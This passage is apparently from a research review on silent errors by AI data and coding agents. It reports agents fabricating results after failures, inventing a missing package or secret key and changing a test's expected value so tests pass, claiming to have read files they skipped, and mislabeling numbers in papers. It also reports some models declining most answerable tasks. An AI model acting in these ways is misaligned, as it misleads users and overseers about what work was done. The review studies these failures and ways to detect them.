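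Both joins are valid and sometimes intended. A shop that sells five shirts, each in five colours, needs all 25 combinations, and an analyst may want only the years that both tables cover. The software therefore can't treat either join as an error without information about the user's purpose.

### The same mistake five times

A user might try to catch the errors that remain after repeated checks like DS-STAR's by running an agent several times and comparing the answers. *Confident and Wrong* tested how consistent wrong answers are across runs. Four models each attempted 50 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified five times, for a total of 1,000 runs. The study compared how often an agent submitted a patch with how often the patch passed the project's tests. It called a task a "silent semantic failure" if the agent submitted a patch in all five runs and every patch was wrong.

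| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs with a correct patch | Tasks with five wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

Of the four models, GPT-5 submitted an answer most often and Gemini least often, yet Gemini solved more tasks than GPT-5. On most tasks, a model either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. GPT-5 submitted a wrong patch in every run on 19 tasks, which accounted for 68% of its failed runs.

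In one task, the astronomy library Astropy converted a certain kind of data to another type when a user added it to a table. The correct fix was to remove this conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that the behavior would change in future. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way and also failed all five times. Claude took 30 to 50 steps per run and GPT-5 took only 7, so the extra steps did not correct the misreading.

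*Confident and Wrong* describes a model's repeated wrong patches as nearly identical, but its measurements support a weaker claim. One of them is the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. It is 0 if the sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are the same. The code in GPT-5's wrong patches to the same task averaged 0.36, compared with 0.05 for patches to unrelated tasks. Patches to unrelated tasks naturally have little in common, so scoring higher than they do is weak evidence that patches are nearly identical. The patches to the same task clearly resembled one another, but the evidence that the model kept making the same mistake comes as much from examples like Astropy as from these scores.

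The study also used the index to compare models. GPT-5 always submitted a wrong patch on 19 tasks, and Llama 4 did so on 33. The index for these two sets was 0.49, which corresponds to 17 shared tasks out of 35 different ones. Because Llama 4 failed on so many tasks, chance alone would produce about 12 or 13 shared ones, an index of about 0.32. If the two sets were unrelated, an overlap of 17 or more would occur less than 1% of the time.

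Models can fail the same task by making different mistakes, and some tasks are harder than others. Faulty tests may also explain part of the overlap in failures. All four models failed 8 of the 50 tasks in every run, and OpenAI's review of the same benchmark found many tests that reject correct repairs. However, on 16 tasks, only one of the models produced five wrong patches, so a second model would often have given a different answer.

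### What agreement is worth

Suppose an agent misreads 40 out of 100 questions and gives the same wrong answer to each of them every time. It understands the other 60, and each run has a 90% chance of answering each one correctly, with random errors that differ from run to run. A single run therefore gets 54 answers right on average. Five runs all agree on the 40 misread questions and on about 35 of the others (60 × 0.9⁵). Only 35 of these 75 unanimous answers, or 47%, are right, so a unanimous answer is less reliable than one from a single run.

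If all the errors had been independent slips, five matching answers would almost certainly have been right. A majority vote in the example gets nearly 60 questions right, because it removes almost all the slips but none of the misreadings. The example is deliberately extreme, since real agents don't repeat every misreading every time. Still, a user needs to know how the agent's errors arise before treating five matching answers as evidence that the answer is right.

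Combining answers from different models has limited benefit because the models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but the vote count doesn't show which model is right. Voting might still help a user who doesn't know in advance which model is best.

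*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared errors were more common between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. When two models both miss a question with three wrong options, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time if they chose at random. Two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. The models answered these questions without running code, and two programs can differ in many more ways than two multiple-choice answers. But an agent that runs code can still start from the same misreading of a question as another model.

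Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If one run returns 3.0 for the Greek gap and another returns 4.8, at least one is wrong, and the user can compare the programs to find the choice that differs.

### Checks written from the same misreading

An agent can also check its own answer, but it has to decide what to check. Suppose it believes that the question about Greece concerns people aged 15 to 24, when the question is actually about people aged 15 to 74. It might confirm that it selected the 15 to 24 age group, that both rates are between 0 and 100, and that the difference is 3.0. The program passes all three checks. To catch the error, the agent would have to reread the question.

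Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which two parts that should protect against each other's failures fail for the same reason. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) applies the idea to agents that write both a program and its tests. Having a second agent write the tests makes a shared error less likely, but only if that agent doesn't pick up the first agent's interpretation from its code or explanation. If both agents use the same model, they may also independently misread the task in the same way.

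Tests are especially weak when the agent writes them from the finished program. According to *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models that saw faulty code often wrote tests that treated the faulty behaviour as correct. On average, fewer than 3% of their tests exposed the fault. The failures in *TDD-Agent* (2026), a study of an agent that develops code and tests together, fit this explanation, since most of the agent's wrong programs passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones.

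Tests also miss mistakes for reasons more common than a shared error. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined 249 runs in which agents submitted wrong programs for finite element analysis, a method for calculating how structures bend and move. Language-model judges found that the tests shared an error with the program in 28.5% of the runs. In 73.1%, the tests covered too few cases, and in 70.3%, the agent relied on general consistency checks like the mass-conservation test in the carbon dioxide example. A run could have more than one of these faults.

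Hamdi and colleagues also found that writing code and testing it are partly separate skills. The model that was best at writing correct programs succeeded in 87.1% of its attempts, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. For another model, 82.6% of tests did both.

Whether a test catches a wrong program also depends on the inputs it uses. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that needed repair after an upgrade of Python or other software. For instance, a newer version of Python adds decimal numbers more accurately, so a total may no longer match the one stored in a company's ledger. Among all the possible wrong repairs in the main part of the study, 41% passed a check that used only typical inputs. When the check included one more input, chosen to trigger the documented change, 6.5% passed.

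In that study, tests from the model that made the repair were no worse than tests from another model. But the models chose only the inputs, and the old program supplied the correct outputs, so a model's misreading of the task couldn't end up in the expected answers. It can when an agent tests its own work, so this result doesn't rule out shared misreadings there.

### How well agents review finished work

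Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding models 280 series of 20 requests, each series based on the history of a real software project. The agent received every request in a fresh conversation and worked on the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests checked whether each request succeeded, but the agent never saw the results.

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but a passing run was only a weak sign that the final version was right. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% still failed the hidden tests, compared with about 9% of the others. The 9% is inferred from the published figures, which give a failure rate of 8.6% for all submissions. The tests may still have led the agents to fix other mistakes before submitting.

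In a separate experiment, each model reviewed 1,090 wrong programs and 1,090 correct ones. Each wrong program was matched with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. Reviewers could write and run tests, but were not told which model had written the code. On average, their judgments were correct 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Reviewer | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
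|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

GPT-6 Astra rejected correct programs about as often as wrong ones, so its apparent strictness doesn't show that it could tell them apart. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer here at telling them apart, but it still accepted more than three quarters of the wrong programs.

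Some models also accepted their own wrong programs more often than those written by other models. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong programs and 75% of other models'. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own and 37% to 52% of other models'. These models also rejected fewer of their own correct programs than of other models', so they seem to have favoured code that matched their own interpretation of the request, whether or not it was right. Four of the ten models showed no clear preference.

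Flawed hidden tests may explain some of the failures. Cuadron and Gupta had language models examine 4,787 failed requests, and the models attributed about 17% of them to tests that were stricter than the request or contradicted it. A reviewer that accepts a program that fails such a test may be right. But even if 17% of the programs marked wrong in the review were correct, most reviewers would still have accepted a large share of the rest.

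Asking an agent to explain its interpretation first doesn't seem to help much either. In *Confident and Wrong*, telling agents to state their understanding of the fault before editing left Claude's success rate at about 65% and changed GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. Telling them to write a failing test first left GPT-5 at 44.0%. When the researchers repaired the fault beforehand but still gave the agents the original bug report, all four models changed the code in 60% to 90% of the runs.

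An unnoticed mistake also makes later requests more likely to fail. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, models failed the next request about 18 percentage points more often after a mistake that nobody had pointed out. Some of that increase arose because those requests were harder to begin with. But when three of the models attempted the same requests on the original developers' code, they failed 9 to 19 points less often.

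## When do agents invent a result instead of reporting failure?

Most of the silent errors described so far came from programs that computed the wrong thing. An agent can also report a figure that no computation produced.

Suppose the agent can't load the Eurostat table but still has to deliver result.json. It could write a program that stores 3.5 under the key "gap_pp". The file would meet the output contract, and the number is believable. This is fabrication, which means handing in data or claims of success that no computation produced. Subtracting the youth rates and reporting 3.0 is an honest mistake, because the agent did calculate that number. If the agent stores 3.5 but tells the user that it is a guess because the table would not load, the result is a disclosed approximation, which the user can accept or reject.

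A fabricated number can also be correct. If the agent stored 4.8 because it had seen that figure in a news article during training, the user would have the correct gap but would wrongly believe the agent had calculated it from the table.

Researchers make much the same distinction. Under the judging rules of *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in agents, an agent that imports eight of ten files is honest if it reports the two failures, but has falsified its report if it claims to have imported all ten. The rules don't count ordinary failures or misunderstandings as deception. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), Guo, Liu and colleagues likewise counted simulated data as honest if the agent or the file itself made clear that it was simulated.

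### Thirty physics papers

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce the numerical results of 30 published physics papers. The agent received the paper and a list of the required files, and had to write all the code itself in a sandbox. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced each result, so the grading software had reference code and data. Each agent attempted every task three times. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex performed best.

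| Aspect | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the method | 5% | 78% |
| Following the output instructions | 5% | 92% |
| Correct code | 30% | 43% |
| Accurate data | 60% | 21% |
| **Overall** | | **34%** |

Of these figures, the 92% is the closest to a completion rate, because it reflects whether the agent produced all the required files with substantial content. The other five combinations of agent and model scored between 18% and 29% overall. None of the six completed any task end to end, which required scoring above 90% on all four aspects.

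Much of the gap between 92% and 21% comes from honest mistakes. In one task, the agent left out a step before a Fourier transform, which shifted the centre of a light pulse by 500 femtoseconds. The pulse then lay outside the period of interest, so the program reported almost no light.

In several tasks, however, the agents made up data. Typically, according to Qiu and colleagues, the agent first wrote a plausible simulation that crashed, ran too slowly or failed to converge. It then filled the required files using a simplified formula, fixed numbers or a curve fitted by hand, rather than finding out why the simulation had failed. The fabrication is hard to spot from the files alone because they have the right names and columns.

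One task used a method for simulating many interacting quantum particles, which builds up the system in a warm-up stage and then improves the result in repeated sweeps. The agent's program seemed to contain both stages, but its "sweeps" only repeated the warm-up. The programs that produced the data for the figures calculated smooth exponential curves from decay rates the agent had written into the code, without using the simulation. Several results were wrong by orders of magnitude.

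A nuclear physics task is harder to classify. The agent solved a much simpler equation than the paper's. Its values for the size and total energy of the nuclei were reasonable, but its energies for individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, against a tolerance of 0.5 MeV. Qiu and colleagues treat this as a faulty implementation, since the agent ran a calculation. A user who knew about the simpler equation could still have used the sizes, so it matters a lot whether the agent mentioned the change.

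The task instructions prohibited hard-coded results. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents lose track of such rules during long periods of writing, debugging and rerunning code. They call this instruction drift, but they did not test the explanation.

Other reproduction studies from 2026 found better results, though on different papers. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), an agent reproduced computational physics papers and came within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of 571 numerical claims. The agent could leave something out honestly by declaring which parts of a paper fitted its time budget. But in early runs, agents often wrongly declared that their software could not do a calculation. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports made-up values in three runs across 15 papers, two of them after the agent could not finish training its models. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026),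 a later benchmark covering several sciences, agents often made good progress on modelling and running code but still failed to validate the result.

### How often failed runs end in invented success

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger sample of 1,794 runs, in which agents using seven models from 2025 carried out tasks through a computer's command line. The agents failed in 1,184 runs. In 26% of those failed runs, or about 308, the agent claimed success and backed the claim with false evidence.

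For each failed run, human annotators also marked the step after which the agent never recovered. In 84% of the runs with fabrication, the fabrication began at or after that step. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to failure and not its cause. The timing only partly supports this, because fabrication that caused the failure would also count as beginning at that step. Still, the mistake that decided the outcome usually came early, at a median of step 7 in runs with a median of 27 steps.

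Agents also failed in other ways. In 18% of the failed runs, the agent stopped soon after it could no longer recover. More often, it kept trying to fix the wrong problem or ran checks that could no longer change the outcome.

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether agents can do machine-learning research, reports a much higher figure of 80%. The benchmark has 201 tasks, but the 80% is 8 of the 10 tasks that the researchers picked for the experimental stage, all carried out by Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A language-model judge with access to the code and logs found that the results in those eight came from synthetic or placeholder data. With only ten tasks, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 44% to 97%, and the figure describes one agent from early 2025.

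The documented cases of fabrication are convincing. Chen and colleagues traced one invalid result through the logs and found that the agent had failed to run the experiment and had generated simulated results instead. Agents made up results even when told not to. In a separate check of ten papers from each of two research systems, people verified the judges' evidence and found faked results in more than half of each system's papers.

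### Tasks that cannot be done

An agent that fails a task might have succeeded with more effort. To rule this out, Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, built software projects that nobody could set up honestly. Each needed a package that the agent had no way to obtain, for example because it was on a company's private server. The project's tests could pass only if the agent wrote a replacement for the package or changed the tests.

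An agent system called SetupX, using the model Qwen3.5 Plus, made the tests pass in all 16 runs when no rule forbade replacement packages. When a rule forbade them and told the agent to report the problem, it still made the tests pass in 15 of 24 runs. In another project, the agent needed a secret key that was not available. It searched for the key, tried to guess it, invented one, and changed the expected value in the test to match.

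These counts depend only on whether the tests passed. If an agent told the user about its replacement package, the run would still count as fabrication in Matter, but here it would be a disclosed approximation. The two established systems in the study mostly recorded such runs as successes, so anyone reading only the final status would have been misled whether or not the agent disclosed the replacement.

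Guo and colleagues created similar situations with 200 simpler tasks, such as answering a question from a file the agent could not open. The share of runs in which the agent did not mention the problem ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. Some agents that could not download a document wrote one themselves and presented it as the download.

In some settings, agents seem less likely to invent a result when the tool reports an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values, such as an account balance, that it could get only from a tool. The tool never returned a usable value. When it reported an error, the model never gave a dishonest answer under the study's main prompt. When it reported "ok" but had blanked out the value, 45.3% of the answers were dishonest. That figure includes answers that repeated the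 unusable content, such as "[REDACTED]", which few users would mistake for a real value.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, agents hid failures even though the broken tools often returned error messages. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can give a plausible answer to a general question about medicine or law without opening the file, but has no basis for guessing the balance of a fictional account.

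### Work that was possible but not done

Agents also claim to have done work that they could have done but didn't. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report what they had covered. All the files fitted into the models' context windows. The researchers checked the logs to see which files the agent had opened, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

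Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They handled the unread files in three ways.

| Report after an incomplete review | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|
| Claimed to have read everything | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups, 80.4% in total, misleading. Only the first group made a false claim, but silence also misleads a user who has asked what the review covered. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, so the problem also occurs in recent models.

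The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that part of the work remained.

Research papers written by agents show a milder form of misreporting. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open problems, and only 21 of the 135 papers passed an integrity check. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of those 21, but it was also the judge. A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, ranked the groups of developers in the same order but passed 12 papers from a sample of 30, where GPT-6 Astra had passed 6.

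Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 211 reported results from some of these papers back to the agents' files and found that 53 lacked proper support. Of those, 47 appeared in the files but had been mislabeled in the papers. One paper gave 1.57 as a measure of extra work in a quantum circuit, but in the files it was the number of seconds a step had taken. Other papers reported the baseline's result as that of the new method, or a single run as an average. The remaining six numbers had no source in the files, though the agent might have computed them and never saved them.

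After weighting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed. Misattributed numbers mislead a reader as much as invented ones but are harder to detect by searching. A check that only searched for each number anywhere in the files would have accepted about 90% of the unsupported numbers.

### Why agents do it

One explanation is that the instructions demand a deliverable, and several experiments have tested this. Guo and colleagues found that agents hid failures more often when the task required a strict output format or had a second step that depended on the first. Matter softened the request by asking the agent to report whether the tests passed instead of making them pass, but the agent fabricated the package in all 24 runs either way.

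A larger change did have an effect. Matter gave Repo2Run, the other established system, a rule against replacement packages and a tool for reporting the problem. With the system's own prompt, which pressed the agent to pass the tests and reminded it at every step, the tests still passed in 13 of 16 runs. With a calmer prompt and no reminders, they never passed, and the agent reported the problem every time. The new prompt was also shorter, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the pressure, but it does show that whether the rule works can depend on the instructions around it.

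There is weaker evidence that agents invent results because they forget rules. SetupX sent Matter's rule to the model again at every step, and some agents quoted it just before breaking it. One then described its replacement package as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround", so it had reinterpreted the rule rather than forgotten it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that papers from longer runs had lower integrity scores, but the link disappeared when they compared runs by the same agent and allowed for differences between tasks. Forgetting may still matter in PRBench, where some tasks allowed up to six hours, but it can't explain all fabrication.

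The third possible cause is training. If graders reward reports that look finished, a model can learn to produce them whether or not it has done the work, much as scoring that gives no credit for abstaining encourages guessing. Smyth and colleagues consider this plausible but did not test it. They cite OpenAI's explanation that o3, an earlier model, made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

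OpenAI reports that it reduced the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The company's later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This doesn't show that the remedy failed, because nobody ran the same test on a version without that training, and the file reviews were long but possible, unlike the training tasks. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models, some with graders that check whether the reported work took place and some with graders that don't.

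### What fabrication does to a completion rate

Suppose an agent delivers results on 60 of 100 tasks, 45 of them right, and reports failure on the other 40. If it instead invents results for 30 of those 40, the completion rate rises from 60% to 90%. If all 30 invented results are wrong, overall accuracy stays at 45%, conditional accuracy falls from 75% to 50%, and the number of wrong results triples from 15 to 45.

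In the command-line study, the agents succeeded in 610 of the 1,794 runs, or 34%. An evaluator who also accepted the roughly 308 fabricated successes would report a success rate of 51%.

PRBench's scoring limits this effect. An agent that matched the best agent's scores for understanding the methods (78) and delivering its files (92), but got no credit for its code or data, would score 0.05 × 78 + 0.05 × 92, or 8.5 out of 100. If only its files counted, it would score 92.

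*PAPERBENCHX* reruns every submitted program from scratch and scores only what the rerun produces, so an agent gains nothing by writing an output file by hand. However, a program with invented constants in its code will print them again. The evaluator still has to compare the values with a reference or read the code.

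## How can an agent finish more tasks without giving more wrong answers?

If an agent submits the first program that runs, more attempts add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. To improve that proportion, the agent has to make better choices before it writes the program, or a check has to stop wrong results before they reach the user. Researchers have tested both approaches, as well as letting the agent decline to answer. They have also tested whether agents that check more of their work make fewer mistakes.

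### Better information

Necula's metadata card led to more correct answers by describing the data to the agent. In *DARE*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried something similar for R, a programming language for statistics. R users share thousands of add-on packages, many of which cover a single specialised method. Language models are trained on much less R than Python, so they often fail to find the right function. A model may then call a function that doesn't exist, which crashes the program, or use a more common method, which runs but gives a different number.

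DARE is a search tool for R functions. Its library describes 8,191 functions, and each entry includes a profile of the data that the function needs, such as normally distributed values or a table of mostly zeros. A small neural network turns the user's request and each entry into vectors (lists of numbers), **q** and **f**, and the tool ranks the functions by how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

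similarity = (**q** · **f**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**f**‖)

Sun and colleagues trained the network on requests, each paired with the right function. It ranked the right function first for 88% of test requests with the data profiles and 77% without them. The agent receives the documentation for the top three functions before it writes any code.

Ten models each attempted 100 statistical tasks with and without DARE, in at most 20 steps per task.

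| Outcome | Without DARE | With DARE |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 318 | 622 |
| Did not finish | 173 | 35 |
| Left out the requested result | 19 | 13 |
| Wrong number or statistic | 358 | 209 |
| Wrong count, shape or selection | 113 | 113 |
| Other wrong result | 19 | 8 |

If the first two kinds of failure count as non-delivery, the completion rate rose from 80.8% to 95.2%. Wrong results of all kinds fell from 490 to 330, so conditional accuracy rose from 39% to 65%, an improvement that retries alone could not have produced.

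One task asked for a score that estimates how strongly a stretch of DNA regulates genes, and the correct value was −0.2185. Without DARE, the agent filtered the data, calculated a simple log ratio instead of the requested score, and reported −0.348. Its program ran without an error. With DARE, the agent received the documentation of a function written for this kind of experiment and got the right value.

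The agents also took fewer steps, an average of 6.5 instead of 9.7. The average cost of a task fell from 7.1 to 4.5 cents, not counting the cost of building the library.

DARE did not reduce the number of wrong counts and selections, probably because documentation describes functions and not the rows of the user's table. As a share of delivered results, they fell slightly, from 14% to 12%. Agents can also misuse good documentation. On one task, all ten models received the right page and still set up a different statistical model from the one requested. Across all tasks, 333 runs went from wrong or unfinished to right, and 29 went the other way.

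The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues built the tasks from example scripts for functions in the library, so the library always contained a suitable function. The reference answer was that function's output, so an answer from a defensible alternative method could be marked wrong. The search was also less accurate for functions left out of the network's training, ranking the right one first for only 73% of requests.

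### Checks on meaning

Yan and colleagues' RADAR, the system that rejected the faulty merge of two rankings, gives its agent better information and checks what a program is about to do. The agent works mainly through typed operations, commands with fixed fields for inputs and results. For example, "Scan" loads a table, "Probe" lists the values in a column, "Query" runs SQL on tables the agent has named, and "Answer" submits the result. RADAR records what each operation returned and compares later operations with that record.

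Suppose the agent filters the Eurostat table for the country code GR. In SQL, a filter for a value that doesn't occur returns an empty table and no error. RADAR can reject the query before it runs, but only if Probe has already listed every value in the column. If the column has d distinct values, L is the list that Probe returned, and τ is the longest list that counts as complete, the condition is

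0 < d ≤ τ, and L contains exactly d values with no repeats

If the list is complete and GR is not on it, RADAR rejects the query and returns the codes that do occur, including EL. If the agent has seen only the first few rows, GR might still occur further down, so the query runs. The rule can't catch the wrong age group in the Greek example, because "15 to 24" is on the list too.

RADAR is more lenient with an empty result. It returns the result with information about the filters and columns involved, and the agent decides whether to accept it.

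Yan and colleagues counted 84 non-deliveries for DS-STAR and 24 for RADAR across 1,054 tasks. RADAR had fewer silent errors too. The researchers also tested versions of RADAR with one part removed.

| System | Silent errors |
|---|---|
| DS-STAR | 405 |
| RADAR | 289 |
| RADAR without its initial exploration of the files | 409 |
| RADAR without its checks and repairs | 377 |

The exploration stage finds relevant files and gives the agent matching rows and passages, along with their sources and how much of each file the search covered. Without this stage, RADAR still had its checks but made about as many silent errors as DS-STAR. Better information therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the checks.

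The checks worked best against the kinds of mistakes they could detect. Faulty transformations, such as bad joins, fell from 12.4% of delivered results with DS-STAR to 3.7% with RADAR, while wrong selections fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. RADAR still made 289 silent errors, twelve times the number of tasks on which it delivered no result.

On the 104 tasks of KramaBench, with the same model, RADAR cost $1.16 in total and took 89 seconds per task, while DS-STAR cost $3.47 and took 307 seconds per task.

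Some checks have to be written for a particular scientific problem, because a general rule about filters can't be used to check whether a simulation obeys a law of physics. In *Rules to Tools*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote checks of this kind. Some measure how far a program's output departs from the equation it should solve. An agent using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash then tried to repair faulty programs for 15 problems, twice per problem in each of two groups. Both groups had the rules in writing and could run Python, but only one also had finished programs that tested the rules.

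The group with finished checks repaired 29 of 30 programs, and the group with only written rules repaired 26. The group with finished checks did better on three problems, worse on one, and the same on eleven. Chance could easily produce such a split (p = 0.625). In a separate set of 12 problems, each group repaired 13 of 24 programs.

The checks also missed most of the real faults, flagging only three of the 15 starting programs, all of which were wrong. For seven of the problems, the researchers had tested the checks by planting a fault in a working program. The checks caught all seven planted faults but only one of the seven real ones. On two of the three problems where the finished checks did better, the checks had found nothing wrong at the start, so it is unclear how they helped. The checks also raised the computing time for running code by 87%, and Ning and colleagues did not record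 how long people spent writing them.

**Auditing the calculation.** Dutta and Moharir propose that an agent write an "execution contract" before it runs a query. The contract lists the tables, the column that links them, the filters, the grouping, and the numerator and denominator of any average. Ordinary software can then check that those columns exist, that the query contains every listed filter, and that the reported answer is what the query returned. They recommend that the agent write the contract before it sees any values, so that it can't adjust its plan to fit a plausible result. They did not test this rule.

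In their test on 100 questions, the contracts made little difference to accuracy. The agent answered 24 questions correctly with a contract and 20 without one. Even with a contract, 11 of the 24 right answers (46%, 95% interval 26% to 67%) came from queries that failed the audit. Some of those queries may have been valid, since the audit software can reject a valid query that differs in form from the reference.

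A user normally has no reference query to compare with, and a contract can contain the same misreading as the program. But the user can read a line such as "people aged 15 to 24" in a few seconds, which is far easier than reading the program.

### Permission to say "cannot be determined"

Even a correct program gives a wrong answer if its data source returns the wrong data. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) studies this problem in APIs, the interfaces through which programs query online services. Some APIs ignore a filter whose name they don't recognise and return the unfiltered count. When the researchers misnamed a filter in a query to ChEMBL, a chemistry database, they got a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, and a success code. They found this or a similar silent fault in 11 of 15 public research APIs.

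For their main test, they built a catalogue of 400 invented records and asked seven openly available models how many records met two or three conditions. In the runs with a fault, the fault recurred on every call, so asking again did not help. An outside program could still detect most faults with a few extra queries, because on a working API

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

where N is the number of records that meet the conditions. Suppose 100 samples come from tumours and 60 of those passed quality control. A working API returns 60 and 40, which add up to 100. If the API ignores the quality filter, it returns 100 both times, and the sum is 200. The mismatch proves that something is wrong, although it doesn't reveal the right count.

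The first three columns of figures cover runs with a fault, and the last covers runs without one.

| Set-up | Wrong | Right | No count given | Right when there was no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Permission to abstain, no check | 73.3% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 86.1% |
| Warning from the check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
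| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The prompt told the models that an API can return wrong data and that they could answer "cannot be determined". This permission alone had almost no effect, because a wrong count looks just like a right one. A warning alone didn't help much either, although the models often noticed it. With an earlier version of the warning, 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it. Combining the permission with the warning worked much better on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model.

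Dip and colleagues' system, SilentGuard, is part of the harness, the ordinary software that carries out the agent's tool calls. After each count, SilentGuard sends the extra queries itself instead of leaving the decision to the model. If the numbers don't add up, it repeats the check once, and if they still don't, it removes the count from the response before the agent sees it. If the agent reports an unverified count anyway, SilentGuard rejects the answer up to twice and then answers that the count cannot be determined. When a check is less certain, such as one based on a pattern learned from earlier responses, SilentGuard only warns the agent.

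**The tasks lost.** SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer, so it lowers the completion rate. If a quarter of the tasks involve a fault, it answers 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers are wrong. Without protection, the models answer 90%, and 24.6% of the answers are wrong. For every hundred tasks, that means:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 68 | 22 | 10 |
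| SilentGuard | 64 | 2 | 33 |

The user gives up about 3.5 right answers to avoid about 20 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 18% of the benefit from a right one. If each missing answer also does harm equal to 20% of that benefit, the threshold rises to about 41%. Most users would still benefit, but someone who needs a figure for every task would be missing some.

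Most of the lost right answers probably came from one type of fault, in which the API ignores the word "not". That fault leaves ordinary counts correct but makes the extra queries return wrong results, so SilentGuard withholds right answers.

Dip and colleagues also tried to recover the missing counts by having the harness calculate them another way. On the types of fault they had planned for, this automatic repair gave the right count in 57.3% of runs and a wrong one in 3.0%. They then tested it without a model on 216 tasks covering six new types of fault. It returned 79 right counts and 102 wrong ones, compared with 41 and 53 for SilentGuard. It marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified, so a user would have had more reason to trust them than an ordinary silent error.

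On nine real APIs, SilentGuard helped the models give more right answers. The researchers gave the models documentation with one misnamed filter, and without SilentGuard they were right only 3.5% of the time. SilentGuard checked each request against the API's published list of filters, rejected the unknown name, and returned the names the API accepts. The models could then correct the request, much as an agent corrects a column name after a crash. Right answers rose to 69.5%, and wrong ones fell from 89.8% to 21.3%. This check alone did just as well as the full SilentGuard.

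Newer models need the protection too. Three versions of GPT-5.6 gave wrong counts in 59% to 89% of the runs with a fault. When the researchers told these models to run the consistency check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5% on average, but accuracy on tasks without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models declined to answer most tasks. With SilentGuard, at most 1.4% of any version's answers to tasks with a fault were wrong, and average accuracy on tasks without a fault was 98.1%.

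### More checking by the agent

Checks that an agent chooses to make are harder to evaluate, because agents that check more may differ in other ways. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) used a cohort study, a method from medicine that follows a group over time and records its habits without trying to change them. The study followed 106 agents, built on nine models, through the same 20 data-analysis tasks. An agent counted as checking if it looked at the data before deciding how to analyse them, for example to see whether the units of a body-mass index were valid. Agents checked on 76% of the tasks and gave a wrong or missing answer on 30%.

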